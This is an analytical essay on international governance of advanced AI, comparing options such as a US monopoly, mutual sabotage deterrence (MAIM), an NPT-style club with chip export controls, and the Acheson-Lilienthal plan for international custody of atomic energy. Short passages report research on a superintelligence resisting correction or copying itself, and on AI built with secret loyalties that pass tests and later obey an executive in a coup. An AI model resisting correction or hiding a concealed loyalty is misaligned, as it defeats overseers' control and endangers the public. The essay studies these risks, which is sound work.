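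In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues picture such a programme as a desert compound where the government gathers chips and researchers. The Commission's own recommendation was less drastic. It mainly proposed giving leading AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority in getting supplies, which could leave several American firms holding the technology.

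Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, considered merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would stop Western firms from racing each other, and pooling their chips could lengthen their lead over China. A government could also guard one project more heavily than several. But they point out that China might respond by racing harder, and that its spies would have a single, more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell whether a merger would reduce racing or theft overall. They are more confident that it would concentrate power, so they lean against it.

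### The dangers of trying to win

A country must gain a lead over its rivals before it can use that lead to work on safety. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing also show why it is dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state, and governments understand this, then no rival can safely let the leader finish building it. The greater the advantage at stake, the more rivals will risk to stop the leader. They think both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race if each could trust the other to keep to it.

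Rendall and colleagues name three ways in which a race to superintelligence could end badly for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or it could win and then lose control of the superintelligence. The third danger is new, because the winners of earlier arms races kept control of their weapons. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals might resist correction or spread copies of itself. A race makes loss of control more likely because unsafe systems are quicker to build. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two rivals to work together on safety.

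Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that the race will happen whatever Washington does, and that stopping would let someone less careful win. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They treat this as a reason to avoid racing, since the least cautious competitor may finish first, but it could equally be a reason to want one holder strong enough to stop the others.

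Their better reply is that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. The technology controls and secrecy of the nuclear arms race are largely missing on both sides, and the United States has even allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. This evidence should not carry too much weight, because the 1940s showed that a government can hide a crash programme. But the same history also supports Bush's warning, since an American project that openly aimed at permanent superiority would give Beijing a strong reason to start its own programme, if it had not already.

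Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government would use its lead the way Aschenbrenner wants. They say the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. A government may use the time its lead provides to get further ahead.

Even a large lead might not let the United States set the terms. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, James Fearon argues that AGI would not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He expects countermeasures to protect arsenals, and he points out that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, an AI monopoly would be a great advantage, much like the atomic one,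 but it would still not allow its owner to invade a nuclear power. Rivals would also have less to fear from it, although they might not believe this. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

### A monopoly's owners at home

The atomic monopoly gave Truman no new way to rule Americans, because a president can't use a nuclear bomb to arrest judges or run a government department. Anyone who tries to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups often fail because they refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation by doing their work.

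They describe three ways it could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. The developers could build in a secret loyalty, so that military systems pass every test but later follow a company executive's orders. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade far more effectively than its opponents. A single national project makes the third much easier, because nobody outside it has a comparable system to help them notice or resist. Rendall and colleagues raise the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who worried about permanent totalitarian rule by a foreign government but gave less attention to an American one.

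A defender of the monopoly could say that private firms already have this power, and that a government project would at least answer to Congress and the courts. That is a fair argument against leaving everything to one firm, but it is less persuasive against having several, because each could expose another's abuses. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that a single project could also adopt: rules that stop its models from helping with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several branches of government. These would help, but the people they are meant to restrain would run the project and have good security reasons for keeping auditors out.

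### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most developed argument that rivals would never let a monopoly form. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

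Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence before anyone else. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and in danger along with everyone else if the Americans failed to control their system. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would disable the project before it finished, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already roughly the situation, and that no treaty is needed to create it.

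A state could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project in steps, starting with espionage, such as hacking the workplace chat or phones of a developer's staff. It could then covertly sabotage the project by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data or by making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

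They expect the stalemate to need maintenance. They say each side should make clear in advance what it would attack and how, and should build its data centres far from cities. Each should also stop trying to make its data centres invulnerable, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections, reporting only whether a site was following the rules, so that no inspector learned its secrets.

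MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is usually no doubt that one has happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on its own estimate of how close the rival is. This makes MAIM more like the preventive war that Washington rejected in the 1940s, though MAIM's first steps are far less violent.

Everything therefore depends on seeing the danger early. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether the AI inside is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The CIA had reports from inside a factory and records of calcium shipped by the wagonload, yet its best guess for the date of the first Soviet atomic test was almost four years late. Spies may do better against AI companies, which hire internationally and discuss their work on ordinary phones. A secret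 government project would be harder to watch and would frighten rivals more. If AI research did speed up tenfold, misjudging a rival's progress by a few months could be decisive.

A state that sees the danger must still find a way to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can pass off damage as bad luck. But a developer that blames its software won't know it has been warned and will try again, probably from a backup. An open attack is a clearer warning but invites retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and think states might change their minds if an intelligence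 explosion were visibly under way, but by then a strike might be too late.

Because of these weaknesses, MAIM cannot be relied on to stop countries from attempting a monopoly. But a country that made the attempt could not know whether its rivals would attack. Mueller suggests that it could protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals with openness and shared technology. Protection would make the project look more threatening under MAIM, and threats of retaliation work badly against an attacker the victim cannot identify. Reassurance is more promising, but sharing technology would weaken the country's monopoly.

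Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to hold each other in check while cooperating against anyone weaker and less predictable. They also want countries to build more chips and military drones at home, to avoid depending on Taiwan, and to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. They reject unrestricted release because they think attackers have the advantage in biology and against old infrastructure. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it.

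## The case for a small club of holders

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to work together against newcomers. The United States and the Soviet Union did this over nuclear weapons in the 1960s, as Cold War rivals. The main result was the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. People who favour a small club doubt that a monopoly can last or that the first few holders will disarm. They think those holders can still stop others from getting the technology, and that this is worth doing even if it is unfair.

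### The treaty's bargain

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Five of the treaty's eleven articles contain its main promises.

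| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear states get them |
| II | The other parties | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | The other parties | To let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no nuclear material goes from peaceful uses into weapons |
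| III | All parties | Not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless the material is under IAEA safeguards |
| IV | All parties | To respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to share equipment and knowledge for it |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. It bars them from helping non-nuclear states to get weapons but not from helping each other, so the United States can lawfully assist Britain with its arsenal. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline, so a government can claim to comply as long as it keeps attending talks.

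Many governments read Article IV as allowing states without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under inspection. A state can therefore keep to the treaty and still come very close to having a bomb.

The non-nuclear states at first had some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to run for 25 years before the parties decided on its future. They gave up that leverage in May 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Under Article X, they can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests.

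Much of the work of keeping the club small happens outside the treaty. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, describes in the magazine Asterisk how exporting countries agreed in 1974 on a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. After India's nuclear test that year, exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, first known as the London Club, to set voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. Governments then wrote these guidelines into their own laws.

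Exporters have set up similar groups for missile technology and for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. In another group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states police sales of arms and related goods and exchange information about them. Buyers have no vote in any of these groups, which makes the groups easy to set up but gives buyers a reason to resent them.

### Why states complied

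Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a "white picket fence". France, China and six states with active weapons programmes refused to join at first. He attributes the regime's later success to military protection, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or force. He thinks a growing belief that countries should not acquire the bomb may have mattered even more.

The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia as long as they went without nuclear weapons of their own. In the early 1970s, after the Americans withdrew one of their two divisions from South Korea, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the financing of South Korea's civilian reactors, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976.

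Washington also pressed Taiwan to end its work on reprocessing in 1976 and 1977. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with details of a continuing programme, the United States made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and South Korea did so in 1975, so membership alone did not stop either of them. Both gave way because they depended on American protection.

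Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, describe this coercion of allies as well as adversaries as a central part of American foreign policy for over seven decades. When coercion failed to stop a country from building a bomb, the United States tried to keep the new arsenal small or secret. They think the policy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but is becoming less effective.

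In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a superpower cannot coerce every state, so enforcement is practical only if most comply voluntarily, in return for benefits such as those in Article IV. The superpowers then have to work together to force the rest to comply, because if only one of them put pressure on its friends, it would bear the whole burden and its rival could take advantage.

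Coe and Vaynman attribute this cooperation to the trouble that new nuclear states had already caused inside each alliance, with France in NATO and China in the communist bloc. They tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. Unlike earlier studies, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), accepts that the two superpowers cooperated but disputes the explanation. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb, and thinks the superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. His more damaging point is that non-proliferation was sacrificed when it got in the way of Cold War strategy. Pakistan, now a nuclear power, is the clearest case. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence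 secretary, said that Washington still objected to its nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being".

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty often cite the difference in its favor.

Kennedy's figure exaggerates that difference. Robichaud reports that Kennedy based it on a more cautious secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study forecast eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many more might follow as the cost of a bomb fell. Four states already had nuclear weapons, so the forecast implied a total of 12 in 1973. The actual number was six. Four of the eight eventually built the bomb, though South Africa later dismantled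 its weapons.

Part of the remaining gap arose because forecasters wrongly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. But he was generalising from a handful of cases, most of them great powers. About a dozen other countries considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s on, and most decided it was not worth building.

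The countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb held back for different reasons. West Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks how much of West Germany's restraint came from the American promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. Sweden gave up the idea of building a bomb without having either an American promise or American troops.

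The treaty's own effect is hard to isolate, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse it. The six holdouts with active weapons programmes were Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. They stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building the bomb, so the fact that four of them built it is not strong evidence that the treaty restrained the countries that joined.

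The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably mattered most to governments that could have built a bomb but preferred not to. These governments needed to know that their neighbours would hold back too, and the treaty made the neighbours' promises public and let inspectors check them. The number of parties grew from 46 to 91 by 1975. The treaty also gave the superpowers a rule to enforce, so the United States, for example, could press Taiwan to keep a promise it had made. The treaty explains a modest part of the gap on its own, and a good deal more when combined with that pressure.

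### Failures and strains

Other governments knew that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme, although Emery-Xu and colleagues cite it as a state that developed the weapons "entirely undetected". In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and foreign pressure made South Africa call off the test. South Africa still built six weapons, and Brands says that American pressure also helped keep them hidden until it decided to dismantle them. Other governments could not stop the programme or establish how far it had got. Until 1991 South Africa was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not have to let inspectors see everything it had.

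North Korea was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered that the country had secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of United Nations sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The treaty's exit clause lets a state build up its nuclear industry as a member and leave when it is ready, although sanctions or an attack may follow.

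The five have greatly reduced their arsenals since the Cold War, when the two superpowers had tens of thousands of weapons aimed at each other. But the reductions have stopped. Before New START expired in February 2026, Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urged the Trump administration to accept a Russian offer to extend it for a year. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. If non-nuclear states gave up the weapons in return for the commitment to disarmament in Article VI, the five have not fully kept their side of the agreement.

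Iran is a party to the treaty too. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. The American delegate to the treaty's review conference said Iran had refused to give the IAEA access and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The Iranian delegate said two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked a country without any. A government with powerful enemies and a secret programme could conclude that North Korea chose better than Iran, because nobody has bombed North Korea since its first nuclear test.

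The review conference, held about every five years, met in New York for four weeks in 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, and the last was weaker on disarmament than the first. The last draft no longer included the call for a successor to New START, the language on no first use or any mention of North Korea.

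The document finally failed because of a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to run future reviews.

Delegates disagreed about who was to blame for the deadlock. The United States accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the deadlock to American insistence on mentioning Iran, and blames all five nuclear powers for the lack of new steps on disarmament.

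Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws a milder conclusion. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, so he thinks future conferences should not focus on such issues. He is right that the treaty's obligations remain in force after a failed conference, and no new state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea. But the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did so in 2022, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime worked because those two governments cooperated. If they are right, the quarrel between the United States and Russia is a more serious problem than the lack of an agreed document.

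### A club for frontier AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an AI version of this regime, NPT+, in which a few great powers would keep transformative AI, try to stop others from acquiring it, and agree among themselves on norms for its use. They would compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to models through APIs.

The main argument for a small club is that governments might agree to it. Excluded states do not have to consent, because suppliers can refuse to sell them chips. The great powers do not have to admit inspectors to their laboratories, because tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring how people use them inside a country. A great power also does not have to fear that joining will weaken it against its main rival, because both keep what they have. An international cap or monopoly, by contrast, would require each rival to trust that the other was not cheating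 or taking over the institution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cheating would do less damage under a club than under a ban, because the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first. A club also leaves fewer suspects if somebody breaks the rules or misuses the technology. This would make attacks easier to trace, whereas users of open-weight models are hard to deter because they can attack anonymously.

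The comparison with a tenth nuclear state applies to the balance between great powers, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because a small country or group that used AI to design a contagious disease could do as much harm as a large country. A club that does not inspect its own members also does little to prevent accidents in their laboratories.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that whether a club is desirable depends on three conditions, and that it is too early to know whether AI meets any of them.

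**Countries outside the club must be able to enjoy the technology's benefits without getting the technology or its dangerous inputs.** Otherwise they lose too much by being excluded and will not accept it. A hospital, for example, can use an AI model over the internet without having its weights. But if advanced AI needs the same chips as the rest of the economy, a club that restricts those chips will be difficult or impossible to maintain.

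**The technology must favour destruction over defence.** Keeping AI in few hands would be essential if small groups could use it to do enormous damage and nobody could defend against it, but exclusion is harder to justify if defenders can keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that incomplete exclusion may make matters worse, because a country that is short of computing power and afraid of its neighbours may put less effort into safety.

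**A small club is enough only if the incentive to take dangerous risks levels off.** It did for nuclear powers once they had secure second-strike forces. The same might happen with AI if developers learned to build a class of systems that reliably did what they intended, and if riskier designs performed only slightly better. If better performance always justified another dangerous risk, a club would only reduce the number of developers taking such risks, and one of them would eventually cause a disaster.

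The last condition looks the furthest from being met. The head of Meta calls a two-month lead incredibly valuable, which implies that the incentive to race has not levelled off.

### Chip export controls

American restrictions on the sale of AI chips are the best available test of how a club might work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it generally refused to grant them. The rules also reached foreign companies, because chipmakers around the world rely on American software and machinery. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these controls as their example of non-proliferation by one country acting alone. (They call them the Chips Act, which is the name of a separate law that subsidises American chip factories.)

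Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version for China whose links to other chips were slow enough to meet the rules. Washington extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had access to some. It used about 2,000 of them to train V3, which it released in December 2024. V3's success showed that a capable team could get near the frontier with hardware the first rules had allowed.

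In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" came closer than anything before it to an NPT for chips:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all.
- Everyone else faced limits on how many they could import, though a government could raise its limit by agreeing to American security terms.

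The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It put Poland, a NATO member, and Israel in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Critics of the NPT had long made the same objection about second-tier status, but this time it came from the government that would have run the club.

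The United States also loosened its controls on China. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, but reversed that decision in July. In December Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule put this into effect. It required officials to consider each application separately and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s, partly to protect its own chipmakers.

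Emery-Xu and colleagues had predicted this kind of erosion. A non-proliferation regime faces pressure from the countries it excludes, which lose out, and from powerful states and companies that would like to sell to them. During the Cold War, Western countries kept technology from the communist bloc through a strict committee, CoCom. They replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement once the bloc was no longer a threat. Washington, however, relaxed the controls on the H200 while it still regarded China as its main competitor in AI.

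#### Smuggling and substitutes

Buyers have also evaded the rules. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into the country in 2024. The wide range is itself worrying, because a club that cannot estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten will struggle to know whether its controls work. Chinese companies can also use chips they could not import by renting computing power in data centres abroad.

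Chinese substitutes are a slower threat to the controls. A ban on imports guarantees customers for domestic manufacturers, and AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up in time. In June 2025 a senior American export official told Congress that Huawei, the strongest of them, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, Nvidia sells millions. Chinese factories could not buy ASML's best machines, which limited the quality and number of chips they could make. The controls still greatly reduced China's computing power then, but they also helped support a domestic chip industry that may one day make them ineffective.

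These results alone don't show whether a small club would work. The NPT worked because two rivals cooperated against everybody else, whereas the chip controls are more like CoCom, with one rival trying to hold back the other. China has no reason to help enforce them and a strong incentive to help its companies get round them. In the club Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind, China would be a member, the United States would not need to restrict China's data centres, and both would refuse to supply third countries. Nobody has tried this. The NPT's history suggests that it could work much better than the chip controls, but Washington would have to accept China as a permanent equal in AI.

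### Haves and have-nots

A club divides the world into countries that may have the technology and countries that may not, usually according to which developed it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that this is probably unavoidable, but answer that the division already exists. Frontier AI is so expensive that small countries depend on large ones, and universities on companies, with or without a treaty. A club could at least require the powerful countries, in return for their position, to guarantee everyone else a share of the economic benefits and perhaps military protection.

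This is a reasonable answer for countries that could not build frontier AI anyway. It is a weaker answer for countries that could, such as France, Japan or India, because they would be giving up a real option.

Article IV of the NPT compensates non-nuclear states with a right to develop nuclear energy themselves, with foreign help. Access to AI models through an API would be weaker compensation, because the models' owner could switch it off. A fairer AI treaty would let these states build and run powerful systems of their own for peaceful purposes. But it would then have a worse version of Article IV's main weakness, which is that civilian technology can bring a country closer to a weapon. A country that can train a powerful civilian model may need to do very little more to have a dangerous one.

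The nuclear powers' record on Article VI will make such promises harder to believe. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told them after the 2026 conference that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers neglected theirs. An AI club could avoid one of the NPT's mistakes by setting dates for its promises, or by letting the agreement lapse unless the excluded states voted to renew it. The great powers would resist both, since much of a club's appeal to them is that they would have to give up little.

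### Whether AI is too general

A different objection, from AI Frontiers, is that the NPT was designed for a weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The most important use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them harmless. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, which governments don't regulate as they do weapons.

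A supporter of the club can reply that it need not cover all AI. It could restrict only the largest clusters of chips and the most capable models, and leave alone the software that reads X-rays or sorts parcels. This is a good reply as long as only frontier systems have the dangerous abilities. It gets weaker as methods improve and smaller systems can do what once took the largest, because the club then has to restrict more and more ordinary technology or accept that outsiders have those abilities too.

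The commentary also argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips and anyone can copy a trained model. Chip controls cannot stop copying, but they can still limit who trains the next frontier model.

Its most interesting point is that nuclear weapons and AI differ in what a country gains by joining the holders. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms how other states treat its owner, so it makes sense to distinguish states that have one from states that don't. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, and a country with the second-best model gets most of the benefits of the best. If so, a club cannot exclude anyone completely, and export controls can only delay other countries. The delay still has some value if defenders use it to repair critical systems before a dangerous capability spreads.

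The commentary argues for standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, over a nuclear-style regime. That should work for problems where everyone benefits from following the same rules. Airlines have commercial reasons to avoid crashes, and a country can close its airspace to an airline that ignores the standards. But a government that expects a military advantage from a risky AI system has a reason to break the rules in secret, and a standards body has no way to stop it.

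## The case for international custody, as made for atomic energy

A standards body leaves the dangerous work with governments and firms. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed instead to give that work to an international authority, which would mine the world's uranium and run its plutonium plants. The plan grew out of a worry about secrecy that Niels Bohr had raised in 1944.

### Bohr's open world

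Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Manhattan Project as an adviser. He expected the bomb to work and feared that secrecy about it would cause an arms race even if nobody wanted one. The physics of fission was public, so other countries would eventually build bombs too. If the Americans and the British hid theirs from their Soviet ally until they used it, the Soviets would assume the worst and pursue their own in secret. Each side would then have to guess how far the other had got, and a cautious government would guess high.

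Bohr therefore wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, and to start talks on controlling it. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, as summarised in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but gave no details on verification, raw materials or existing plants. In an open letter to the United Nations in 1950, he called his goal an "open world", where countries could see what others were doing and would not have to take a rival's word for it.

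Bohr persuaded neither Roosevelt nor Churchill. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe the president mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. When Roosevelt and Churchill promised each other full collaboration that September, they also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the secrecy kept more from Congress than from Stalin. Stalin also learned that his allies were hiding the bomb from him.

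The openness Bohr proposed would have required a much larger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States, and this problem affected every later plan. The United States already published a great deal about its science and industry, while Stalin's government kept factory locations secret and relied on controlling what its citizens knew.

### Why inspection was not enough

The first detailed American plans relied on inspectors. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first share basic science and then accept UN inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included Bush, Conant and even Groves, the most confident supporter of the American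 monopoly.

Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They concluded unanimously that a ban enforced only by inspectors would fail.

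The consultants had started by trying to design an inspection system. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and much the same plants, so an inspector who found a working reactor would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters, they would have to keep track of where the country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

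They also doubted that good people would take the job, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition. They thought an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind in the science, leaving its inspectors unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Their most important objection was political. As long as countries ran their own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme as insurance. Cameras, seals and satellites have since greatly reduced the work of inspection, so the figure of 300 is badly out of date, but they do not remove the motive to cheat.

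### An authority that would own the mines

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. Their list had four entries:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
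- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on all four. Countries and companies could do everything else, such as use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power with fuel leased from the Authority. But about half of all atomic power would still belong to the Authority, because only the dangerous reactors could make fuel for the safe ones, and they would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor.

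Common ownership changes what an inspector has to prove. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, whereas finding a mine would not by itself prove a violation if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants called an unauthorized mine a "red light". They believed that bombs would always require uranium and that rich deposits existed in only a few kinds of terrain. The Authority would therefore mostly have to look for things that should not exist. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority in.

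The Authority would also do research, including on weapons, so that it would be the first to know if a new method made a safe activity dangerous. The consultants expected research to attract better staff than policing would. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would see what was happening there.

No UN guard could hold a plutonium plant against the host country's army. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries so that none had a commanding share. If a government seized the plant on its territory, the rest of the world would know at once that it was preparing for war, and its rivals could seize similar plants within their own borders. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs, so that a government would still be well short of a weapon when it seized them.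 That warning would be long enough only if breakout time exceeded the time other countries needed to notice and act.

This arrangement had a serious drawback. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so a balance required building dangerous plants in countries that had none. If the Authority then collapsed, several countries would be left with working plutonium plants and people who knew how to run them. The consultants admitted that their plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, but argued that it was going to end anyway. They were right about the Soviet Union, but their argument is less convincing for any host country that would not have built such plants itself.

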